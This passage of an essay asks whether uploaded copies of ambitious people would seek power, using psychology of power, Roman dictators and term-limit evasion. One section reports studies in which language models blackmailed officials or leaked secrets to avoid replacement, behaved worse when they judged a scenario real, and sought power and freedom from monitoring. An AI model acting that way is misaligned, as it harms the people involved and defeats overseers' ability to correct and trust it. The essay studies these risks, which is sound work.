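More recent psychology also distinguishes how people like to gain influence. *Social power motives, gendered traits, and aggression in eSports*, a 2026 survey of online gamers, describes three motives: dominance, which works by coercion; prestige, which works by earning respect; and leadership, which means taking responsibility for a group's goals. Dominance tends to go with anger and aggression, and leadership with emotional stability and helpfulness. So two equally ambitious people may pursue power in very different ways, and their copies would too.

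Some of an ambitious person's good behavior may depend on having an audience. People with a strong need for power care a lot about their reputation, and *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* reports that arousing this need can make people share money more generously, depending on whether others are present. A copy running 1,000 times faster than a human would wait most of a day, by its own clock, for a colleague's one-minute reply. It might therefore care less about the admiration that kept its original generous.

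### Motives the original never had

Lammers's finding gives more reason to worry about the copy than about the hotelier. The hotelier has a home, a passport and the right to quit, while the copy runs on a machine whose owner can slow it down, make it work around the clock or delete it. If people want power mainly to escape other people's control, even a copy of someone with no desire to rule others might want power badly.

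Suppose the owner may delete the copy when the job is done, and the copy considers deletion exactly as bad as a failed bid. Let *q* be the chance of deletion when the copy makes no bid. The threshold in the earlier calculation then falls from 3/7 to 3(1 − *q*)/7.

| Chance of deletion if the copy does nothing | Chance of success that makes the bid worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 43% |
| 50% | 21% |
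| 90% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 0.43% |

An owner who plans to delete the copy soon removes most of its reason for restraint. Incentives can also encourage restraint. If the copy expects ten times its present resources for finishing the job honestly, its threshold rises to 57%. But this works only if the copy believes the promise, and what it remembers of its original's experience with employers may make it doubtful.

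Some copies would mind deletion less than others. If the original is alive and well, a copy that has run for a week might think of deletion as losing a week's memories. A copy of a different person, or of the same person in a different mood, might think of it as death. The owner could ask the original beforehand how they would feel, but the original has never faced deletion and might guess wrong.

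One participant in an online debate about AI risk imagined that engineers upload a randomly selected modern American, run the upload at 1,000 times human speed, copy it a billion times, and put the copies to work throughout the economy, with automatic upgrades every week. The participant's gut feeling was a 90% chance that the copies would seize power and a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe. Someone else replied that enslaved people would naturally take a chance to free themselves, and that this doesn't tell us much about AI. But part of the danger comes from how the owner treats the copies, and the owner can change that without finding a better person to copy.

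Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that a copy will have its original's feelings about being a slave or a second-class citizen, so society must either forbid uploading or give uploads rights as close to human rights as possible. But if those rights prevented an owner from deleting or pausing a copy at will, the owner would lose the simplest way to stop it. Dearnaley's voting plan could also leave copies with a grievance. All copies of a person would share one vote, so each of a million copies would have a millionth of the vote it remembers having.

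### Whom the copy would care about

A copy might hold back from seeking power because it cares about someone who would suffer if it didn't, most obviously its original. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth (2025) proposes "weak upload sufficiency", the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. Under this claim, an emulation that came to dominate the world would protect its original from danger and try to improve their life. Wyeth also proposes "strong upload sufficiency", the claim that near-perfect alignment is possible, so that the emulation could act as an agent for what the original wanted before the upload, even if the original wanted nothing for the emulation.

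Wyeth is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one is roughly true of some people but not others. His evidence is mostly introspective. He feels protective towards past versions of himself, expects that as a copy he would feel the same way about his original, and half-seriously practices for that situation by not squashing bugs. But if an original made the copy work constantly for no reward, the copy might try to escape and take over the original's life, which it would remember as its own. Torture could probably turn almost any copy against its original, and so might running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane.

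Whether a copy would compete with its original depends largely on whether the person's ambitions refer to themselves. If the hotelier wants a particular chain to become the largest in the country, the copy wants that too, and they can work together. If the hotelier's wish is "I want to own the largest chain", the copy has the same wish, but "I" now means the copy, so the two are rivals for the same hotels. Wyeth calls such values indexical, and accepts that a copy may fail to serve an original who holds them strongly. Few values are more indexical than ambition for personal wealth or office, so Wyeth's sentimental attachment to other versions of himself may be a poor guide to ambitious people.

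Even if the weak claim is true, it protects only the original. The copy might enrich its original by taking everyone else's property. One commenter on Wyeth's essay described meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to give other people no moral weight. A perfect copy of that executive would be dangerous even if it were fond of its original. Wyeth's answer was to upload more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent ones could band together against any sociopaths. They would probably need to, because if one person in ten would take $10 trillion without consent (the low end of Barnett's guess), a random group of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one who would.

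Dearnaley judges uploads from everyone else's point of view and concludes that they are not aligned at all, either with humans or with each other. Dearnaley defines an aligned agent as one that has no self-interest and wants to survive only so that it can go on helping people. Dearnaley compares such an agent to an angel, and no human meets the standard, not even a very good parent. Most people fall well short of it without ever trying to seize power, and a copy could too.

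Dearnaley doesn't believe that a power-hungry copy would be easy to satisfy, even though virtual palaces, banquets and servants cost almost nothing. People also want security, savings, admiration from their near-equals, and the ability to make others do things the way they think best. They want palaces for their relatives too, and a copy's relatives may still live in the physical world. Many of these wants can only be met by controlling other people. Dictators don't usually retire once they live in luxury, partly because they have made too many enemies to retire safely.

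This is a good reply to anyone who hopes virtual luxuries would keep a copy from seeking power, but its examples are dictators. A retired teacher who already has enough money and the neighbors' respect wants some of the same things, and gets them without controlling anybody. Wyeth mainly asks whether the original can trust the copy, and Dearnaley asks whether the rest of us can, so the two essays conflict less than they seem to. If someone other than the original owns the copy, Dearnaley's question is the one that matters.

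### Tests on language models

Nobody can yet put a faithful copy in front of a tempting opportunity, but researchers have tested language models, which learn from human text and, like a copy, have owners who can replace them. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. They often disobeyed direct orders not to. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic had not seen such behavior in real use, and called an even more extreme scenario, in which a model could let an executive die, "extremely contrived".

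Some newer models do far better. When researchers put 22 models through similar scenarios, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did harm in 0–1% of runs, even after reading that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2, however, killed the executive every time it had the chance. The improvement in some assistants may not carry over to copies of people. Developers can train an assistant until it stops blackmailing people, but if they did the same to a copy whose original would resort to blackmail, the copy would no longer be faithful.

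The models' behavior also depended on whether they expected to get caught. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* told three models facing deactivation how likely an audit was, at levels from 0 to 95%. Harmful behavior fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated chance rose. One would expect roughly the same from a person considering a bid for power, and it suggests that good behavior under heavy supervision can be a poor guide to behavior without it.

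Testing a copy would run into the same problem. Zvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes a finding that Claude blackmailed 55% of the time when it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded it was a test. A copy of an intelligent person would suspect that its owner might test it. Unlike an ordinary employer, the owner could restore the copy from the same file before each test and try a thousand different situations without its remembering any of them. But if the original knew about this plan before the scan, every copy would know about it too.

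It isn't clear that the models were trying to preserve themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only two suitable studies of self-preservation and judged that both gave weak evidence for it. Some models justified their actions by what was good for the company, not by their own survival. The scenarios also left harm as the only way for a model to keep its goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. Neither study looked for quieter strategies, such as hiding abilities or slowly gathering resources, which a clever and patient copy would be more likely to use.

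Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models for a wider set of motives, including power-seeking, self-preservation, excessive curiosity, favoring AI over humans, and flattery. Within the Qwen family, versions that reasoned before answering were more capable but scored worse on these motives overall. This gives slight reason to doubt that more time to think makes a mind more restrained, but it isn't strong evidence about a person with years to think, because the combined score includes motives such as flattery that have little to do with seizing power.

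The experiment most directly relevant to copying a good person comes from *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026). The researchers trained some models to follow principles for a virtuous agent, based on Aristotle's ethics, and others to follow principles for a subordinate one. The virtuous models did especially well at refusing to help with weapons, crime and harassment. But with more training, they also became more likely to seek wealth, power, self-improvement and freedom from monitoring. The subordinate models were the least likely to seek these things, but the easiest for a malicious user to misuse.

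Del Pinal and colleagues' results partly reflect their principles for a virtuous agent, which included autonomy and a sense of self-worth. Most descriptions of an admirable person would include both. Many decent people would object if someone proposed to shut them down or alter their minds without giving a reason, and so would a faithful copy of one of them.

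## Estimating from experiments how power changes behaviour

The calculations so far assumed that the hotelier wants the same things before and after gaining power. If power makes people more selfish, a copy of someone who would never try to gain power could still become dangerous if its owner gave it some.

Psychologists have two accounts of why powerful people behave badly. In one, power corrupts, so almost anyone who gets it becomes more selfish. In the other, power reveals the character people already had. Powerful people no longer have to please others, so the kind ones act more kindly and the selfish ones more selfishly. Under either account, a faithful copy would do what its original would do with the same power, but the accounts differ on how well anyone could predict what that would be. A close study of the hotelier's character is a good guide to the copy if power mostly reveals character,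 but a poor one if power mostly corrupts, however favourable the findings.

To test the accounts fairly, an experimenter has to assign power at random, because selfish people may be the ones who seek it. If power corrupts, the people who receive it should behave worse on average, and honest people should get worse along with everyone else. If power reveals character, the average may hardly move, but the gap between good and bad people should widen. A simpler effect can look like corruption. Power brings bigger rewards for cheating, and someone who wouldn't cheat a customer for $50 might do it for $5,000 without having changed.

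### Boldness and generosity

Most recent research starts from the approach-inhibition theory, which Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) set out in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*. According to the theory, everyone tends both to go after rewards (approach) and to watch for threats and hold back (inhibition). Powerful people enjoy more rewards and freedom, which strengthens approach, so the theory predicts that they will feel good, notice opportunities, think quickly and automatically, and act with little restraint. People without power face more threats, punishments and social limits, which strengthens inhibition.

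The largest test of the theory, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), combined 1,712 results from 813 samples with 269,534 participants, and on the whole supported it. Power was linked to approach more strongly than powerlessness was linked to inhibition. Power also seemed to affect behaviour mainly through feelings and less through thinking.

In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), lead author Tyler Sabey compares power to caffeine because it strengthens whatever tendencies a person already has. In the studies Sabey reviewed, powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also to take risks, behave aggressively and sexually harass people. These findings fit the idea that power reveals character, but the theory is that power makes people bolder, and a bold person can be generous or greedy. A powerful copy would probably act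 more readily on its wishes, whatever they were.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people on how a temporary feeling of power affects generosity. On average, feeling powerful made no significant difference to how much people helped others.

An average effect of zero can have more than one cause. If power reveals character, it might make half of people 10 points more generous on some scale and the other half 10 points less generous, which would leave the average unchanged. The average would also stay the same if the experimenters never managed to make anyone feel powerful. The spread of the results could distinguish these cases. If power changes people in opposite directions, those who have it should differ from one another more than those who don't.

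### Findings that have weakened

Many experiments on power may never have made anyone feel powerful. They often rely on priming, in which participants describe a time when they had power over somebody, or fill in the missing letters of words such as "controlling". *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports tests of both methods, with hypotheses registered in advance and nearly 300 participants in each test. Neither method worked. On a seven-point scale, people who had recalled having power rated their sense of power at 4.50, while people who had recalled being in someone else's power rated theirs at 4.64.

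In defense of priming, Lammers and colleagues (2017) found that recalling an experience of power affects people more when the memory comes easily, which could explain why the method fails in some groups. That may be right, but many published findings would still depend on a method that works only some of the time.

One of the best-known findings almost vanished in a larger replication. In 2006 the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. In one experiment, 42 students read about a colleague who has a bad meal and then emails the friend who recommended the restaurant to say that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The reader knows that this is sarcasm, but the friend doesn't. Students who had recalled having power were more inclined to think the friend would recognise the sarcasm. The gap between the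 groups was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large. When Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 2,969 people, the gap was 0.03.

Another of Galinsky's experiments asked people to draw a letter E on their own forehead. Those primed by recalling a time they had power more often drew it so that it read correctly to themselves. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, found no clear effect, though their estimate was too imprecise to exclude a moderate one. The popular idea that powerful people stop noticing what others think therefore now has little experimental support, at least when people only remember having power.

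Feeling powerful may also change people less than one would expect. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes a 2015 study in which people who stood in expansive poses reported feeling more powerful but took no more risks and showed no hormonal changes.

Some of the older findings are also in doubt. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated a 2009 experiment with 295 people, more than twice the original number. It did not find the reported effects on people's readiness to act, and found only some of those on stereotyping. Diederik Stapel, a co-author of the 2009 paper, was later found to have fabricated data in dozens of papers. He also co-wrote Lammers (2010), which reported that powerful people cheat more than others do but condemn cheating more strictly. Such hypocrisy would matter in a copy, but the finding needs confirmation from researchers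 with no connection to Stapel.

Earlier psychologists had given people something closer to real power, though with very few participants. In 1972 David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated company. Half of the students could transfer workers and raise or cut their pay, and the other half could not. As MacLellan (2013) recounts in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, the students with these powers relied on persuasion in only 16% of their 198 attempts to influence workers, compared with 100% for the others. The others had little except persuasion to use, so the contrast is less striking than it looks.

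In Kipnis's experiment, students with formal powers also rated their workers lower and were more likely to think that the workers made an effort only for the pay. 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 79% of the other students. But each group had only 14 students, so those percentages represent five people and eleven. Four decades later, MacLellan found no published replication. In MacLellan's small pilot, students with formal powers used them in only one of sixteen attempts.

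The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is far more famous but probably weaker evidence. Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned healthy students to be guards or prisoners in a university basement, and stopped the planned two-week experiment after six days. Guards had forced prisoners to do push-ups, kept them from the bathroom and made them sleep on concrete. In 2019 the researcher Thibault Le Texier reported from the experiment's archives that the staff had told the guards how to treat the prisoners, so the guards may have been cruel as much because they were obedient as because power had corrupted them. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* adds that a small group of young men cannot represent the full range of human personality. If the guards were doing what they thought the staff wanted, an owner who tells a copy to be tough with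 its subordinates may be a greater danger than the copy's power.

Social class is a poor substitute for power in these studies, since a rich person may have authority over nobody. In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues reported more unethical behavior among people of higher status, which seemed to support the idea that high position corrupts. But the early samples were small, and *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* lists two original findings on class and unethical behavior that came from 81 and 108 people. A more recent meta-analysis, which Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, found that people of higher class are slightly more likely to share and cooperate.

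### Real money and real followers

The best experiments let people decide what happens to other people's money instead of priming them. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) randomly appointed 162 Swiss business students as leaders and gave each of them one or three followers. A leader could keep a default split of the money, share it more equally, or take an extra 50 points, which reduced the followers' total by 60. Some leaders could also choose to take an extra 150 points, which reduced the followers' total by 180. Followers had no say and didn't know who their leader was. The table gives the estimated share of leaders who took extra money.

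| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Leaders with the most power were twice as likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense as leaders with the least. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but better offers could explain much of the difference. The third option pays 50 points and the fourth pays 150, so a leader who would refuse 50 but accept 150 would take the fourth without having changed. The number of followers matters too, because taking 50 points costs a single follower 60 but costs each of three followers only 20. A leader who won't cost anyone more than they gain themselves would refuse with one follower and accept with three.

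That kind of reasoning becomes more dangerous as the number of people grows. A copy that managed the savings of a million people could take a dollar from each and gain a million dollars without leaving anyone much worse off. A person who would never rob a neighbor might find that acceptable, and so might their copy.

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders through three stages of five decisions each. Beforehand, only 3% of all participants said a responsible leader should take the extra money. The researchers then gave 72 of the leaders two more followers in the second stage and the 150-point option in the third. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking the money, 81% of those who gained power took it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of those who gained none. So more than half of the students whose power did not increase still broke their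 own standard when nobody could identify them.

The timing also suggests that the lucrative option mattered a great deal. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of taking extra money in all five rounds was 20% in the first stage. It rose to 25% once they had more followers, an increase small enough to be due to chance, and to 39% once they had the lucrative option. For the other leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

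Leaders who scored higher for honesty on a personality test took less to begin with, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty reduced the effect of power. Only 72 leaders gained power, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate protective effect. The effect of power was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone.

The increase from 39% to 78% multiplies the odds of taking the money by about 5.5. If power multiplied everyone's odds equally, someone much more honest than the average student, who took the money 5% of the time with little power, would take it roughly 23% of the time with more. They would still be far better to copy than most people, but a good record from a life without power would make the copy look safer than it was.

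*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence that power changes people. The researchers also varied how many followers and options leaders had, and found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral issues in a less principled way. A larger payout can explain why someone takes more money, but it less easily explains why they reason differently about right and wrong. Giurge and colleagues also report that power increased self-interest outside the setting where leaders held it. They call the evidence that poorer reasoning led to more selfish choices only suggestive.

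Theories disagree about how power affects moral judgment. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes one theory in which powerful people prefer rules because rules protect their rank. In another, feeling powerful makes people think more abstractly, so they pay more attention to outcomes. The second effect would be more worrying in a copy, because someone who cares mainly about outcomes can more easily convince themselves to seize power for the general good.

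### Who gets better and who gets worse

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) provides the clearest support for the idea that power reveals character. The researchers measured moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a strong moral identity acted less selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a weak one acted more selfishly. Feeling powerful seemed to make the first group more alert to moral questions and the second group less so.

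That result seems to conflict with Bendahan's, where honesty gave no visible protection. But DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, whereas Bendahan's leaders also had a growing amount of money available to them. Feeling powerful may strengthen a good person's principles while the money works against them. If so, an owner can get more of the benefit by giving a copy authority over decisions from which it gains nothing.

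Concern for others seems to matter in a similar way. MacLellan describes a 2001 experiment by Serena Chen and colleagues in which students divided work between themselves and absent people. Students who thought of relationships as exchanges gave the absent people more of the work, while those who felt responsible for others' welfare took more of it themselves.

Power may also make people more confident in whatever they are thinking at the time. Grigorios Lamprinakos and colleagues reported in 2024 that it can increase or decrease cheating, depending on which thoughts it makes people trust. Someone honest who is in a cynical mood might then be a worse person to copy than their general character suggests. A living person's mood passes, but if an owner starts every copy from the same saved file, they all start in the same mood.

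Other work suggests that power changes some people's characters but leaves others' mostly unchanged. Mead and colleagues (2018) studied whether gaining power increases the exploitative and entitled part of narcissism. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that it did, and that the harm was greatest among those who wanted power most. Those people's past would show that they were a bad choice, but they would behave even worse than it suggests.

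The kind of power matters too. *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (Aleksandra Cislak and Aleksandra Cichocka, University of Kent, 2018) describes three studies of people working in Polish and American organizations. Power over others was associated with more aggression and exploitation, and control over one's own life with less. A senior executive usually has both kinds of power, but a copy might run a large company while its owner decided when it could rest and whether it would exist next week. It would then have the kind of power associated with exploiting people and little of the kind associated with treating them well. However, the studies compared different people, and aggressive people may be better at getting power over others.

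On balance, the experiments suggest that power makes most people more willing to take what is available, and that character affects how much they take and occasionally reverses the effect. Sturm and Antonakis (2015) reached much the same view in an earlier review, *Interpersonal Power*, writing that power usually brings a sense of entitlement but that its consequences are not always bad.

### Accountability, legitimacy and insecurity

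Bendahan's leaders knew that nobody could identify or punish them, so their choices are a guide to what people do without accountability. A copy whose owner read its logs and could act on them should do better, though it is hard to say how much. In the results that Zhu and colleagues combined, the effect of power on generosity depended on whether other people could see the behavior. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* reported a similar pattern for the effect of arousing a need for power.

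Accountability would work less well if power made people stop caring what others think. Several researchers quoted in *Notes on the Psychology of Power* believe it does, but the preregistered tests give this little support. People's sense of power had almost no correlation with their concern for their reputation (−0.06 in one test and −0.01 in another). Neither test gave anyone real power, so the results may not apply to someone who controls their own auditors.

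Holding power and feeling powerful can also have opposite effects on restraint. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024) combined 261 results from 245 samples. Having power made people feel powerful, which made them less restrained, but having power also directly made them more restrained. One plausible reason is that real positions come with duties and scrutiny, which a participant who only remembers being in charge doesn't face. The feeling explained more of people's behavior than the position did, so an owner can't rely on a job title to make a copy careful.

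Wei and Jiao also found that feeling powerful had stronger effects where power distance was high, that is, where people accepted unequal power as normal. A copy that sees its rank as natural may therefore be less restrained than one that sees its authority as lent to it. Asking the copy probably wouldn't reveal which view it held. *Power shapes power construal* reports that people in powerful positions tend to describe power as something to use for others' benefit, and that a sense of entitlement leads them to do so. A copy could talk sincerely about service because it had come to feel that it deserved to be in charge.

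*Powerlessness Also Corrupts* found that people with less power lie more to promote themselves. The approach-inhibition theory also links a lack of power to threat and caution. A copy in high office that its owner can delete has power over the people below it but almost none over the owner. It might be bold with its subordinates and dishonest with its owner. This would be a problem because the owner would rely on the copy's own reports to learn how it treats everyone else.

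### From the laboratory to a data center

Some of these findings should carry over to a copy fairly well. A faithful copy would weigh a tempting offer as its original would, so if the original is more tempted when the sum is larger and the harm is spread more thinly, the copy will be too. Differences between people should also carry over to their copies. The size of the effects is much less certain, because no participant in a laboratory experiment has held the kind of power a copy might hold.

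The stakes in Bendahan's second experiment were small, with leaders going home with between $35 and $98. Larger rewards would tempt more people, but the wrong would also be greater. Taking a few dollars from a fellow student in an experiment about dividing money is at most a minor wrong, and some of the students who did it would presumably never steal a pension. The laboratory could therefore make people look either worse or better than they would be in high office.

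The experiments are also very short. Bendahan's first one took about 15 minutes. A longer one, described on the LSE blog, followed 108 managers and leaders for ten workdays and used a psychological exercise on half of those days to study the feeling of power. A copy running 1,000 times faster than a human would live through those two weeks in 20 minutes. Nobody has measured how twenty years of power would change a randomly chosen person, and the copy could live through them in just over a calendar week.

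Participants also know that their power will end soon. A student who takes too much from a follower today might sit next to that follower in a lecture tomorrow, and has no reason to start thinking of themselves as a ruler. A copy might expect to keep its power indefinitely, or to lose it only when it is deleted. Either way, it would lack one ordinary reason for treating subordinates well, which is that they may later be its equals.

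Finally, these studies mostly look at how people with power treat people without it. Psychologists know little about how powerful people treat one another. They may compete, or they may band together against everyone else. An owner who plans to give several copies high positions so that they can monitor one another would be relying on the kind of relationship that experimenters have studied least.

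## Estimating the odds of abuse from rulers and officials

Experimenters can assign power at random, but only briefly and over small sums. Rulers and officials have held real power for years, and there have been enough of them to count how many abused it. To estimate the odds of abuse, we have to divide that count by the number of people who had a realistic chance to abuse power, and that number is hard to find.

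Usurpers are famous, but people who could have seized power and didn't are hard to count because they rarely left any record of the decision. Dividing the number of usurpers by everyone who ever held high office gives too low a rate, since most officeholders never had a chance to seize power, while dividing by only the people historians remember as threats gives too high a rate. Counting years instead of people gives too much weight to rulers who stay for a long time. If ten rulers each leave after four years and an eleventh stays for forty, only one in eleven clung to power, but that ruler accounts for half the years of rule.

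### Roman dictators

Devereaux (2022), in *The Roman Dictatorship*, counts about 70 men who served about 85 terms as dictator of the Roman Republic between 501 and 202 BC. One of the two consuls, the Republic's highest elected officers, named a dictator to deal with a particular emergency, usually a war. The dictator had almost complete authority over that emergency until he had resolved it, or for six months at most. None of these men seized the state or led a major revolt. Cincinnatus became a legend for resigning in 458 BC, but dictators normally gave up power, and he was unusual only in doing so after fifteen days.

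Wilson's *Dictator* (2021) examines 66 cases and finds only one dictator who tried to stay in office after finishing his task. Wilson also doubts that the six-month limit mattered much in practice, since some dictators served longer. In Wilson's view, the real rule was a custom, set by the first dictators, of resigning as soon as the job was done.

Even if every term had carried a 3.5% risk of a seizure of power, the chance of seeing none in 85 terms would have been about one in twenty. So the record seems to rule out a rate much higher than that, though Romans wrote the surviving accounts long after the early dictators were dead and may have flattered their ancestors. But the rate describes only men who held this particular office, and Devereaux argues that a dictator couldn't have overthrown the Republic even if he had wanted to. The other officials stayed in their posts and had no reason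 to obey him once his term was over. He couldn't make laws by himself, and the tribunes, who protected the common people, were outside his authority and could obstruct him. His soldiers were citizens serving for a season, so he would have had to persuade voters to give up their right to vote.

A dictator also had good reasons to leave early. The term was so short that he gained little by serving all of it, and if he saved the city and resigned at once, his reputation could help him for the rest of his career. We can't tell how many of the 70 would have behaved as well without these pressures. Almost none of them may have had a realistic chance to keep power, in which case their record is excellent evidence about the Republic's design but almost no evidence about Roman character.

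After 202 BC the Romans stopped appointing dictators for more than a century. In 82 BC the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla captured Rome, and while his army killed thousands of his opponents, he had an assembly make him dictator. Devereaux considers this a new office with an old name. Sulla could make laws by decree and expel senators, the tribunes couldn't block him, and he had no time limit. He resigned after rewriting the constitution. Julius Caesar revived Sulla's version of the office in 49 BC and made himself dictator for life in 44 BC, and senators killed him within two months.

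In the early Republic a commander usually left before his soldiers became more loyal to him than to the state. But a growing empire needed longer campaigns, and by Sulla's time a general could keep the same army for years. Sulla had been in command for three years when he first marched on Rome, and had led the same army for more than five years by his second march. His soldiers also knew that if he lost, their service might look like treason. Caesar had commanded in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC. Devereaux concludes that "It is the guardrails, not the office, that matter," because both men took Rome before they became dictators.

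The rate of abuse was far higher among Romans who had a loyal army than among the dictators of the early Republic, but we can't really say more than that. Devereaux discusses four men with long commands: Marius, Sulla, Pompey and Caesar. Three of the four (75%) took Rome by force at some point, though Marius did so thirteen years after his long command had ended. Pompey disbanded his army when he came home in 62 BC. But Devereaux picked these men to explain how the Republic fell. Metellus Pius commanded in Spain for about eight years and Lucullus in the east for about seven, and both went home quietly. Adding them lowers the rate to 50%, and including more commanders would probably lower it further.

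This suggests judging the risk from a copy less by its job title than by who would follow its orders after its term ended. The hotelier's copy might take years to win the loyalty of a human staff, but it might have that loyalty from the first day if its staff were other copies of the hotelier.

### Presidents at the end of their terms

Term limits provide a better denominator, because every president who reaches one has to decide whether to leave. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) found that a president's final term ran out 234 times in 106 countries between 2000 and August 2018. They counted 60 attempts to get around the limit, and 40 succeeded. Sixty out of 234 is 26%, although Versteeg and colleagues describe the share as about one-third. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of presidents tried.

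| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Rule through a chosen successor | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents ignored the constitution outright, and 46 of the 60 attempts came from leaders who had first won power in democratic elections. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions asking for Paul Kagame to be allowed another term, and 98.9% of voters then approved the change. Kagame had not said what he intended, and afterwards accepted with apparent reluctance. An owner watching for an obvious rebellion could easily miss a copy that behaved similarly, for example by finishing a project well, letting its grateful users ask for an extension, and agreeing to stay.

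When a president's attempt to stay in office failed, the usual reason was public resistance. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court, in Colombia, that had ever stopped such an attempt, and judges more often helped the president stay.

Rates of 26% or 50% understate how many presidents were willing to stay past their term limits, because Versteeg and colleagues counted a case only if somebody took serious steps. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay on but didn't try because he knew it would never succeed, so he counts as having respected the limit. There must be others like him who never admitted it. Poor odds of success are also a plausible reason why attempts are so rare in the strongest democracies, where presidents certainly have less chance of succeeding, though they may also be better people.

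Two in three attempts succeeded, which also suggests that presidents wait for good odds. The imaginary hotelier in the earlier calculation, who needed a 43% chance of success before making a bid for power, would behave in much the same way, making no attempt in most years and succeeding more than 43% of the time on average.

The count errs in the other direction in a few respects. Six of the 60 attempts were meant to benefit a past or future president. Some leaders appear more than once, such as Álvaro Uribe of Colombia, who succeeded in 2006 and failed in 2010. The count also leaves out presidents who lost an election before they reached the limit and so had no choice about giving up power. But it also excludes Xi Jinping, whose second term had not yet expired, though China had already abolished the limit. He began a third term in 2023. In 2025 El Salvador's legislature, which President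 Nayib Bukele's party controlled, abolished presidential term limits.

The type of term limit may also matter. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a rule that makes them leave for one term than one that bars them for good, because they can hope to come back. The gap also gives their rivals time to grow stronger. A copy's owner could do the equivalent by pausing it and promising to run it again, instead of deleting it.

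### Why some rulers can't afford to retire

Most dictators don't choose when they leave. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 whose cause of removal was clear, 205 (68%) were removed by members of their own regime. Popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

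We can't use these figures to estimate how many dictators would have retired willingly, because they leave out everyone who died in office or followed the rules. But they show that dictators have most to fear from the people around them, whose cooperation they need to rule. Svolik argues that a dictator who wants to be free of this threat usually takes small steps. Allies who aren't sure that a rebellion would work may let each step pass, until the dictator is too strong for them to remove. Svolik expects this to be rare, but it happened with Stalin, who died of a stroke, and with Fidel Castro, who ruled Cuba for half a century. A copy that could replace its human colleagues with more copies of itself could reach the same position in fewer steps.

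What happens to leaders after they leave office depends heavily on how they leave. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, used the Archigos dataset to follow 2,130 national leaders from 1919 to 2003. Among those who left by their country's normal rules, 8% suffered exile, prison or death within a year. Among those who were forced out, 80% did, with 41% going into exile, 22% going to prison and 18% dying violently.

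The 8% risk from resigning mostly describes leaders who have done nothing terrible, because they are the most likely to leave normally. A dictator who has jailed rivals and stolen from the treasury knows he faces a much higher risk, so it would be a mistake to reassure him with the 8% figure.

This can trap a ruler in office. Suppose a ruler has a 5% chance each year of being forced out, or about 40% over ten years. If 80% of ousted rulers are punished, the chance of punishment over the decade is 32%. The ruler is then safer resigning today if that carries an 8% risk of punishment, but safer staying if it carries a 50% risk, even if they are tired of the job. Staying may require further crimes, and each one raises the risk of leaving.

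Rulers who fear losing power can do enormous harm to other people, even if they don't enjoy power for its own sake. In 1978 Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, turned against some of his own supporters in the army, and a group of them fled into Tanzania after a failed revolt. Amin sent troops after them and started a war. Goemans found more generally that leaders who started international conflicts were less likely to be forced out. An earlier study by Goemans concluded that German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they knew they were losing because they feared what would happen to them if they stopped.

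### Years in office

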